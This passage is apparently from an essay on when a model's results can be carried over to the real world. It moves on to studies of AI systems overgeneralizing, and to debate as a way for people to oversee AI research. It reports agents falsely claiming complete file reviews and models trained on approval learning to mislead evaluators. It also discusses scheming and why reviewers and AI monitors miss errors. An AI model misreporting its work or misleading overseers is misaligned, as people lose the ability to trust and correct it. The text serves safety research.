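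DeAngelo and Stulz had a legitimate reason for the exclusions. They wanted to show that high leverage can arise without any distortion. They also write that their model "can explain" why bank leverage rose over about 150 years. That claim is defensible if they mean that the model offers a possible explanation. Calling it the actual explanation would require showing that taxes, state guarantees and reckless managers had little to do with the rise. Admati and Hellwig argue in *Bank Leverage, Welfare, and Regulation* that more realistic assumptions overturn the conclusion that high leverage is desirable. They think incentives to take risks at other people's expense explain banks' behaviour much better.

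Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object to the filter itself, arguing that economists should test a doubtful model rigorously against evidence wherever possible rather than reject it beforehand. The history of geology gives them some support. In the 1920s many geologists rejected continental drift partly because they knew of no force that could push a continent through the ocean floor. The continents do move, although the geologists were right that they don't push through the ocean floor.

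Testing has limits too. DeAngelo and Stulz's model and Admati and Hellwig's account both correctly predict that banks borrow heavily, so that observation isn't evidence for one over the other. Better tests might distinguish them, but a regulator may have to set a limit on bank borrowing before anyone has run those tests. It seems reasonable to let researchers study a model that fails the filter, as Hatcher and Minford want, but not to base policy on it until it has passed a test that a rival explanation would have failed.

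### The Ricardian vice and model-land

In a passage that Blancas (2012) quotes, the economist Joseph Schumpeter complains about theorists who hold one quantity after another fixed until the result they want is almost a tautology. Profits then depend on the price of wheat, for example, because nothing else in the model can change. He wrote that such a theory "can never be refuted and lacks nothing save sense". He called the habit of applying such results to practical problems the "Ricardian vice", after the economist David Ricardo.

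Ricardo's claim that workers would not bear a tax on wages is an example. If workers must take home 100 and the government takes 10% of wages, employers have to pay about 111 and so bear the whole tax. This conclusion is certain only because the model holds take-home pay fixed. If take-home pay can fall, employers might go on paying 100, and workers would take home 90.

Schumpeter was probably unfair to Ricardo, who said he chose his figures only to illustrate a principle and who did not believe that real wages could never change. But Schumpeter noticed that removing every complication from a model makes its derivation more certain, and that a reader can easily mistake this for certainty about the world.

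Computer simulations can contain so much detail that people forget they are looking at a model. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" to mean a hypothetical world in which researchers compare simulations only with other simulations and know every flaw of their models perfectly. People stay in model-land partly because researchers use the same phrase, such as "global average temperature", for the number in the computer and for the temperature of the Earth. Thompson and Smith recommend distinguishing the two quantities, which helps prevent a phrase from changing its meaning between the analysis and the conclusion.

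A model assigns no probability to events it cannot represent. Before 2007, many central banks used models of the economy with no financial sector. Thompson and Smith think this may have ruled out a banking collapse in the models, though not in the world. They add that anyone who presents simulation results at face value is implicitly judging the model's structure to be perfect. Almost nobody would accept that claim about the model's applicability if it were written out.

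Thompson and Smith describe two ways out of model-land. One is for what they call weather-like tasks, in which forecasters make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes. Forecasters can test the model on cases that nobody used to build it, and so learn how far ahead to trust it. Forecasters could run today's weather models a whole year ahead, for instance, but the result would contain less information than a record of past temperatures for that time of year. Working with a network of humanitarian charities, Thompson and Smith found that forecasts could give several days' useful warning of a heatwave in Pakistan. Where they expect a forecast to add almost nothing, they would tell the charities to decide on other grounds. They reject the common defence that a poor model is at least the best one available.

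For climate-like tasks, the outcome will come too late, or only once, so there is no record of past forecasts and outcomes to check the model against. Experts then have to judge how the model relates to reality and state its known limits. Thompson and Smith's example is the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC took the range that contained the central 90% of model results for temperature in 2100 and judged only that the real temperature was "likely" to fall within it, which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. It therefore allowed up to about a one-in-three chance that the temperature would fall outside the range, although only one in ten model results did.

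Expert judgement, the second way out, can also be wrong, and nobody can check it in time. The IPCC's experts had also worked on the models they were judging. Still, readers could see the experts' adjustment and argue about its size, which they could not have done if the report had printed the models' range as a 90% probability.

### Robustness

Forbidding authors to take a result beyond its model would be far worse than letting some take it too far, because it would rule out all predictions. Doctors use the results of past drug trials to treat people who weren't in them, and engineers tow small hulls through tanks to learn about ships. An author may therefore extend a result, but needs a good reason to do so.

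One such reason is that the result still holds when someone changes the doubtful assumption. Philosophers call this robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins, who brought the idea into ecology in 1966, wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

A standard example concerns a farmer who sprays an insect pest with a poison that also kills the insects' predators. Let V be the number of pests and P the number of predators. The pests multiply at a rate r and the predators die at a rate m. Predators catch pests at a rate aVP, and b is the number of new predators that each catch supports. The poison kills both at a rate d. Then

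V′ = (r − d)V − aVP and P′ = abVP − (m + d)P.

The numbers balance when neither changes, which gives

V = (m + d)/(ab) and P = (r − d)/a.

So the spray reduces the predators and increases the pests. With r = 1, m = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the farmer has 40% more pests and 20% fewer predators than without it.

These equations assume that pests never run out of food, which is false. If their growth slows as they approach some maximum number K, r becomes r(1 − V/K). But the balance for the predators doesn't involve r, so V is still (m + d)/(ab) and the pests still increase by 40%, provided that some predators survive. In 2008, Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman found that this result, the Volterra principle, still holds when the pests' food is limited and also appears in simulations that follow individual animals. The author can therefore explain why the false assumption of unlimited food doesn't affect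 this conclusion.

The weakness is that all the models may share another false assumption. In the equations above, food limits the number of predators. Suppose instead that the predators are birds and that a shortage of nesting sites keeps their number at N, with or without the spray. The pests then balance at

V = K(1 − (d + aN)/r),

which falls as d rises. Spraying now works, and no amount of variation in the pests' food supply would have revealed it.

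The prisoner's dilemma has the same weakness. Rational players still defect if the payoffs change but keep their order, or if there are many rounds and both players know which is the last. An author could test hundreds of such variants and report that the result is very robust, but every variant would have a known last round, which two neighbouring fishing crews do not have.

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober raised a more general objection in 1993. If at least one model in a group is true, whatever they all imply is true, but if every model is false, it is not clear why their agreement should count as evidence. Robustness analysis can partly answer this objection by showing that the result does not depend on a particular false assumption, which is often what a critic has questioned. Other evidence still has to support the assumptions the models share.

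Running one model many times does not help with errors in the model's structure. Forecasters deal with uncertainty about today's weather by starting a simulation from many slightly different conditions, but every run uses the same equations. Thompson and Smith argue that even slight structural errors will in time make a model's probability forecasts badly wrong. They call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect for small errors in the starting conditions. In 2019, Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg disputed how common such sensitivity is. Even if they are right, a forecaster can learn little about a structural error from the agreement of a thousand runs that all contain it.

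### Shared mechanisms

Evidence that the same mechanism operates in the model and in the target is often more persuasive than agreement among models. The philosopher Daniel Steel developed this approach in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould on peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer in rats but hardly at all in mice, so toxicologists needed to know which animal was the better guide to humans. They could trace what the body does with the poison and compare the stages at which species were likely to differ, without having to decide which animal resembles us more overall. Mice neutralize the dangerous product very effectively, while rats and humans do so much less well, so rats are the better guide.

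Steel was addressing a problem he calls the extrapolator's circle. A researcher seems to need knowledge of the target to know that a model resembles it in the relevant ways, but a researcher who had that knowledge would not need the model. Steel answers that comparing a few critical stages takes much less knowledge than working out the whole result in the target. For example, toxicologists can study how human liver tissue handles aflatoxin without exposing people to it.

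This works only if the researchers know which stages matter. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks. The irregular beats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed them, so the mechanism looked clear. When researchers ran a large trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo. The doctors were right about each link they had traced, but they had missed that the drugs also had another effect on the heart, which could itself cause fatal rhythms.

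A mechanism can also be present without producing the result. Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss such cases in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). An experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s found that young children learned more in smaller classes. When California cut class sizes statewide in 1996, it had to find thousands of teachers and classrooms at once. Many of the new teachers were not fully qualified, and the official evaluation could not establish that the policy had raised achievement.

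Children in California presumably benefit from a teacher's attention as much as children in Tennessee do. Cartwright argues that this is not enough, and that policymakers also have to ask whether the supporting factors, such as enough good teachers, will be present in California. Nobody has a method for listing every supporting factor in advance, and the original researchers may never have noticed one that was always present. Someone who knows the new place well may be better at spotting which factors it lacks.

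### Facts about the domain

In *Applications of small-e empiricism*, Norton (2026) argues that no general rule can justify an inference that goes beyond the evidence. In his material theory of induction, facts about the particular domain justify each such inference, and people have to learn those facts from experience.

For years he has compared two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. The first inference is good and the second is bad, because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally agree in properties like melting point, while "wax" covers many different mixtures.

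The theory also explains how a result can travel a long way safely. In 1610 Galileo saw bright points on the dark side of the Moon, near the line between day and night, and concluded that they were mountain peaks catching the sun. He put the Moon's radius at 1,000 miles and the distance of some of these points from the line at 100 miles. A ray of sunlight that grazes the surface at the line and then reaches a peak forms one side of a right-angled triangle, so the peak's distance from the Moon's centre is

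√(1000² + 100²) ≈ 1005 miles.

That makes the mountain about 5 miles high, though Galileo more cautiously wrote that it was over 4. His figure was somewhat too large for most lunar mountains, but his reasoning was sound. It required only that light travels in straight lines on the Moon and that solid objects block it there, not that the Moon is like the Earth in general. The Moon's dark patches are plains of dry lava, but some astronomers took them for seas. That seemed reasonable if the Moon resembled the Earth, but no comparable fact supported it.

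Norton warns that people often assume degrees of support must be probabilities, without checking that facts about the case justify this, and so risk results that are artefacts of the mathematics. The warning applies directly to model-land. On this view, a storm that appears in 30% of a model's runs has a 30% chance of happening only if facts about the atmosphere and the model justify that number.

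He also describes what he calls fatal abstraction, in which people remove everything specific to each science from a concept and find that nothing useful is true of what remains. His examples are causation and possibility, but "competition" may be risky in the same way. Firms, species and political parties all compete, but sharing that word doesn't make a theorem about competing firms apply to species. Facts about species have to support it.

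One objection is that the justifying facts need justification too. People learned from experience that samples of an element are alike, but that inference needed further facts, and so on without end. Norton replies in an earlier book that scientific results support one another, like the stones of an arch, so no fact has to come first. Critics can answer that a set of false beliefs might also support itself. Norton's reply is more convincing for chemistry, where a mistake about elements would soon conflict with many other results, than for a young field with few independent results.

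The theory is also hard to apply without knowing the domain. An overseer who has never heard of elements cannot tell the bismuth inference from the wax one. But from the theory, the overseer at least knows to ask for the fact about bismuth that makes a few samples enough. The author should be able to name it, and a chemist can then check it.

### Questions to ask of an extension

If an author cannot answer one of these questions, the conclusion may still be true, but it needs to be narrower or more conditional until someone finds an answer.

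- Does the conclusion keep every condition that the derivation used, and do its words still have the same meanings?
- Does the argument show that something can happen, that it usually happens or that it will happen here?
- Which omitted factor would be most likely to change the result, and is that factor present in the target?
- If the result survived changes to the model, which assumptions did all the versions share?
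- What fact about the target, as opposed to the model, supports carrying the result over, and how does anyone know it?
- Could the mechanism be present while something that it depends on is missing, or while another effect works against it?
- When a critic weakened an assumption, did the author weaken the conclusion as well?

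## How often AI systems overextend, and why overseers miss it

No one seems to have directly counted how often AI systems overextend a model in a long argument. Researchers have instead measured related mistakes, such as summaries that drop a study's conditions, answers that use a true fact from the wrong year, and research reports whose conclusions are broader than their evidence. The rates differ enormously, partly because each study counts something different.

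### Summaries that drop the conditions

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. Two coders labelled each original and each summary as restricted or generalized. A text counted as generalized if it did at least one of the following:

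- It stated a result as a generic, which is a claim about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "75%". "Parental warmth is protective" is an example.
- It put a result in the present tense. The past tense ties a result to the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two.

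One of the originals reported a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide and concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe option for such patients. It omitted the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety that the original conclusion didn't make. Anyone who uses the summary as a premise will not see that the original conclusion had conditions to check.

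Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 had only restricted conclusions. The table shows in how many of those 80 each of the newer systems turned the restricted conclusions into generalized ones.

| System | Simple request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested |
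| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Across the systems, an accuracy request that included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing" raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of about 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may bring it about, but they didn't test that explanation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved when asked for accuracy. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

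Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of the full medical articles with summaries people had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human-written ones. The human writers were experts addressing other experts, so the gap might have been smaller if the comparison had used summaries by university press offices.

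These figures measure faithfulness to the original, and an unfaithful summary can still be right. If a summary changes "the drug lowered blood pressure" to "the drug lowers blood pressure", the evidence may well support both claims. The method would also miss any overextension by the scientists themselves, because a faithful summary would repeat it. The systems date from 2023 to early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how often current systems overextend.

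### True facts about the wrong case

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, studied a mistake that is closer to a false applicability claim. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on a particular time, place or entity. One might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, which was $9.00. For each question they prepared three short passages:

- The correct passage gives the right answer, $9.00 on 1 January 2015.
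- The out-of-scope passage gives a true fact about another case, $10.00 on 1 January 2016.
- The false passage gives the wrong answer for the right case, $10.00 on 1 January 2015.

The out-of-scope and false passages point to the same wrong option. The options also include "Insufficient information".

Wang and colleagues tested six language models, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly without a passage. When they added the out-of-scope passage, the models switched to the wrong option it suggested in 29.3% of cases on average, compared with 75.4% for the false passage. OLMo-2-13B raised the out-of-scope average by switching in 72.8% of cases; the other five models averaged 20.6%.

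Some of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which are easy to dislodge. On a subset of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues kept only those that a system got right under three orderings of the options. The rate for out-of-scope passages fell from 27.7% to 17.6%, and to 9.5% without OLMo-2-13B. The effect seems real but is much smaller for facts that a system reliably gets right.

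The systems often failed to identify passages that were about another case. When asked in a separate test whether each passage applied to the question, they correctly rejected 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages, although every passage stated its year, place or entity outright. Gemma-3-12B rejected 97%, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected about a third. When a system rejected a passage, it still chose the wrong answer from that passage 20.3% of the time. The rate was between 7% and 19% for the five systems other than OLMo-2-13B. Because judging and answering were separate requests, the results don't show whether a system detected the mismatch while it was answering.

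Larger systems can show a similar gap. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) describes tests with pairs of structural problems, one consistent and one with a flaw that leaves it with no valid solution. Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of the cases it got wrong. In five of those, it still gave numbers for a state that cannot exist, such as the forces in a structure under a load that would already have made it collapse. An overseer therefore can't assume that a system that can identify a limit will stay within it.

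Wang and colleagues also tried telling the systems to use only applicable passages. With the out-of-scope passage alone, wrong answers of the kind it suggested fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but correct answers also fell, from 56.8% to 7.0%, and abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%. This happened because the systems were also told not to correct a passage from outside knowledge, and to abstain if no passage applied. A system that recognized the 2016 wage as irrelevant was therefore supposed to abstain, even though it had correctly given the 2015 wage earlier. Most of the abstentions followed the instruction, but the systems stopped giving answers they had previously got right. When the only passage was the correct one, the instruction also reduced accuracy, from 98.7% to 91.3%.

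Putting the correct passage next to the out-of-scope one worked much better, and the systems then chose the wrong option only 0.9% of the time. With the correct passage present, the false passage still misled them 21.0% of the time, and much more often when the false passage came first. This suggests that a true fact about another case does little harm when the systems also have the fact about the right case, but people generally use a model because they lack that fact.

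All six systems were fairly small open-weight ones, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of those that had one. Larger systems that reason first may do better. But the test was about as easy as such a check gets, because each passage was a single claim with its scope spelled out. Comparing two dates is much simpler than working out whether two fishing crews resemble players in a one-shot game. A supplement of 25 questions came closest to that problem, using passages that held only under a different condition. These passages misled the systems in 21% of cases, but this figure is rough because each system had only 10 to 15 usable questions.

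### Research reports by 2026 systems

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested more capable systems on longer texts. Its seven systems search for sources and write reports with citations. The paper calls a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of which support it, but the conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole supports.

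To measure this, the researchers used language models to extract each report's main conclusions and search the cited documents twice, once for support and once for qualifications and contrary findings. Another language model then scored each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treated a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. On the largest of their four question sets, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions and 29% of GPT-5.6 Luna's reached that level, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Scores of 4 or 5 were rare, at 2% to 6% of conclusions, except for Gemini, at 35%, and the two open research systems.

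One recurring pattern is what Singha Roy and colleagues call scope expansion. For example, a report claimed that a family of image-recognition systems needs far fewer parameters than its rivals and is less prone to overfitting. The cited papers showed some advantages in particular comparisons and the opposite in others. Another pattern is combining several results into a conclusion that nobody tested. A report might claim that three techniques together will speed up a system, when each was only shown to do so separately in some setting. Questions about which of two approaches was more promising seemed especially likely to produce claims that smooth over mixed results, because they encourage the writer to choose one.

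The scores depend on a language model's judgement, so Singha Roy and colleagues had two people score 73 of the claims. The language model came within one point of the first person's score 93% of the time. But of the claims the model scored 3 or higher, that person scored only 62% that high. The two people also disagreed with each other on some claims. The percentages are probably more reliable for comparing systems than as absolute rates.

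The systems also worked mostly from search snippets. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore tried giving the systems the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both.

| Share of conclusions scored 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
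| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

This is more encouraging than the earlier results on instructions. The new reports were longer and had nearly as many conclusions, so the systems did not respond by saying less. An instruction to state a result's limits can't help much if the writer has never seen them, and perhaps these systems did better because they could find the qualifications in the documents and add them to their claims.

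### Overclaiming in AI-written research

When an AI system runs its own experiments, it also decides which conditions to test. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave coding agents a simulated light detector in ice and asked whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two other frontier systems, the agent got a result that held on the data it presented, but either its own data contradicted its explanation or it made a general claim after testing only one or two distances.

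Three of the agents, for example, measured the share of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event. The share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons at 10 metres, but 51% for both at 25 metres. The measure mainly reflected how much light reached the detector, but the agents had taken the difference as a sign that light from electrons starts more sharply. Some agents limited their claims to the distances where their method worked and still gave a false explanation of why it worked. This matters because anyone who wants to extend the result would use the explanation to predict where it stops holding.

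Eulig proposes checking such a claim by testing it again under a neighbouring condition. In these runs, the check flagged the overgeneralized claims without anyone having to know the right answer. Retesting is easy in a simulation, where the distance can be changed, but for a claim about arms races there is nothing to rerun. The study also covers only one task and 28 runs, so the rates may not carry over to other research.

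*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested more open questions. Two research teams with unpublished papers each had an AI agent work on the same questions as their own paper for six days, then graded the agent's paper as reviewers would. Both teams rejected the papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and presented the failures as substantive findings. A test can find nothing because it is too small, so the conclusion that the ideas did not work went beyond the evidence. The reviewers had their own answers to the questions and knew that an AI system had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. A further run with a different system had similar problems.

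AI systems overextend even in mathematics, where theorems state their own conditions. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) audited eight AI-written proofs by hand and found that every one relied on an important premise it had not justified. In one, the AI system applied a known formula to a modified version of the setting for which mathematicians had proved it, even though the question was about that modification. Eight proofs are too few to estimate a rate, and AI systems have since produced major proofs that a computer has checked. A computer check would catch this kind of mistake because it requires a proof that each theorem's conditions hold, but prose arguments about the world don't get that check.

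The automated audit in the same study missed the problem in four of the eight proofs. In all four, the premise was implicit because the proof named a theorem or carried out a standard manipulation without noting that this step needed special conditions. The overextended argument about the prisoner's dilemma also rests on an unstated premise, that all rational agents meet only once.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied systems that report work they didn't do, which is a different kind of overclaiming from overextension. They asked agents running twelve language models to review sets of files. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8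 times as often as agents that had read everything. An overseer may take "no exceptions found" as support for a general claim, but the report is much weaker evidence if the agent didn't look for exceptions.

The measured rate of overclaiming also depends on what researchers count. In tests of *ScientistCrew* (2026), a group of AI agents that write and check papers, people labelled 178 sentences from five papers and marked 5 as overreaching. That rate, under 3%, is far below the rates for smoothed conclusions. But most sentences in a paper describe methods or report numbers, while Singha Roy and colleagues scored only the main conclusions. Overseers act on the conclusions, so a low rate across all sentences gives them little reassurance.

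### Why the errors might escape review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that careful reviewers could accept research full of such errors. They focus on a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to show that the next, more capable system is safe. That research would produce an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). They think this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents are not sabotaging the work.

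Bowkis and colleagues start from the premise that researchers can't safely put a powerful AI system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker systems, and each proxy is a model of the real situation. A system that tells the truth in 500 test conversations may not do so when it controls something valuable, so somebody has to judge how much to infer from the tests. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

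Support for this comes from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Scientists usually recover from such errors because later work exposes them. With an overconfident safety estimate, however, the first clear sign of the error might be the harm itself. This is an argument by analogy, and no one has measured how often people misjudge safety tests. Still, the applicability claim is the step that matters most and is hardest to check.

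#### Training on approval

If developers train AI systems by rewarding outputs that look right to people, training removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an untrained system makes 60 invalid steps, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 40 overextensions, of which they catch 20%. If training removes errors at those rates, 6 invalid steps and 32 overextensions remain. The system now makes far fewer errors, but 84% of them are overextensions, and reviewers will catch about 31% of the total, down from 62% before training.

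In this example the research still gets better, because fewer errors get past the reviewer than before. But a clean review now means less than the reviewer's earlier success rate would suggest. For AI-written research to be worse than human research overall, as Bowkis and colleagues think it could be, training would need to have another effect, such as making the remaining errors more persuasive.

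There is some evidence that training a model on human approval can make its errors harder for people to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared language models before and after such training. Afterwards, people approved of the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the task, although the answers were hardly more correct. On questions about a text, evaluators' error rate rose from 41% to 48% with one training signal and from 43% to 59% with another. On programming tasks, it rose from 31% to 46%. These were older systems and tasks with known answers, so the results do not show how large the effect is in current research agents.

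Readers' weaknesses also affect which errors go unnoticed. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people how widely one-sentence research findings applied and how credible they were. Laypeople took generics such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" to be broader and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. Dropping a qualifier may therefore make a claim more convincing to a lay or AI overseer. However, the participants rated isolated sentences, without the original studies to compare them with.

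Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would tip off the system being tested. AI agents can also produce more research than people have time to read properly. Both points are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues give little direct evidence of how often either one makes reviewers miss an error.

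#### Errors that AI systems share

Bowkis and colleagues argue that several studies, or several AI reviewers, can't be relied on to make up for each other's mistakes, because the mistakes are correlated. Take ten papers that each have a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least one in twenty. The uncertainty stated in each paper could be correct, and someone who combined the papers as though they were independent would still be far too confident. AI systems that share training data have the same weakness as models in a robustness analysis that share an assumption.

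This part of the argument has the most measurement behind it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of language models judge the same short factual claims. If two reviewers each accept a fraction p of the false claims they see, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two AI reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between AI systems' answers, both will miss 8%, twice as many. In the worst comparison, 37% of the claims that both systems accepted were false.

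Choosing reviewers from different developers helped only a little. In one version of the test, which read the systems' internal activations instead of their answers, it reduced the correlation between reviewers from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. A second reviewer from a different developer can be less similar to the first but also less accurate.

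Adding more AI reviewers also has limited benefit, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was worth about as much as two independent ones on short tests of inference, and the best single judge did at least about as well as the panel. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. All of these tests use short items with known answers. AI reviewers probably also share blind spots about whether an argument's model applies, which takes more judgement, but these results don't establish that.

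#### What nobody has compared

Bowkis and colleagues' central claim is still a prediction that errors in AI-written research will be harder to find than errors in human research. They acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Testing the prediction would require comparing how often reviewers miss errors in the two kinds of work. The studies of overclaiming can't provide that comparison because each counts only errors that somebody found.

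AI reviewers did raise many of the objections to the two rejected papers that the human experts made later. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems as they worked. The agents responded to these reviews by adding caveats to their existing findings and carrying on in the same direction.

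## Whether debate exposes an overextension

The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could respond to an AI reviewer by adding a caveat and continuing. In a debate, an opposing AI system wins only if the judge rejects the conclusion, so it has a reason to look for the assumption the conclusion depends on. Whether it can use what it finds depends on the debate's rules and the question the judge must answer.

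### How recursive debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a human decides which one gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that a judge who could not find a flaw alone would recognize it when an opponent pointed it out.

In the recursive form of the game, one debater splits its claim into smaller claims that together support it. The other debater contests one of them, and the two then argue only about that one, splitting it again if necessary. They stop when they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check, and whoever wins on that claim wins the debate.

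*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that has written a long change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes only one step, which relies on a library. The system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the installed version is different from the one documented. The judge can check which version is installed without understanding the program.

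Irving and colleagues also argued theoretically that a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in the class PSPACE if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. PSPACE covers every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe detailed rules they developed at OpenAI in 2019 by having people debate physics puzzles. Each debater supports its position with two to four short claims and then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater who concedes an objection has to add it to its own argument. If the debater challenges the objection instead, the next round can be about whether the objection is good. The researchers wanted judges to take at most ten minutes and pick the right answer more than 90% of the time.

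### The prisoner's dilemma in a recursive debate

Suppose an author defends the conclusion that rational agents cannot cooperate, and lists lines 1 to 5 of the prisoner's dilemma argument as subclaims. Under the simplest rules, the opponent has to contest one of them. If it picks line 1, the judge looks at the payoff table, sees that 5 is more than 3, and the author wins. The other four lines also hold for players who meet once. The fault is in the step from line 5 to line 6, which the author did not list as a claim, so the opponent cannot contest it even if it knows exactly what is wrong.

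Nobody seems to have run this debate, so the outcome is a deduction from the rules. But Barnes and colleagues saw something similar in their physics debates, where dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of misleading implications. Their remedy is to add a question to every round about which answer is better given the claims made so far. The opponent can contest that question instead of one of the claims.

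With this remedy, the opponent can attack line 6 directly. It might describe two agents who expect to meet again and gain more by cooperating. The judge then only has to decide whether such agents are rational and whether the verdict covers them, which requires little knowledge of game theory.

The author might reply that it only ever meant agents who meet once. Barnes and Christiano also have a rule for this, which lets the opponent question a copy of the author saved when it made the statement, before it knew which line of attack was coming. The copy has to say whether "rational agents" includes agents who will meet again. The opponent can produce the counterexample if the copy says yes, and the verdict becomes much narrower if it says no. This would make it harder for an author to change the status of an assumption under pressure, as Musgrave conjectured people do.

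An unstated premise is easier to contest once someone writes it down. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) concerns a related task, finding arguments in tweets that leave out a component. Its annotation scheme adds the missing inference as an "if … then" premise, so that the premises together entail the conclusion. In an argument based on the prisoner's dilemma, the premise would be "if players who meet once both defect, then rational agents cannot cooperate". The annotators record an unstated component only if it is controversial. This limit is sensible because every argument has many harmless unstated components.

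The judge's instructions also affect whether a debate exposes an overextension. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an experiment on debates between language models, instructed AI judges to rely only on the arguments in the transcript and to consider an unstated assumption only if those arguments clearly and necessarily implied it. Line 6 might rest on the assumption that agents never meet again, or on the assumption that meeting again makes no difference. Since it doesn't necessarily imply either one, a judge following these instructions might ignore both unless the opponent raised them. The rule is reasonable for a fair contest, but it leaves the opponent to notice the missing premise. When both debaters are copies of one system, as they often are in experiments, the opponent may overlook the same premise the author did.

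### When both answers depend on the model

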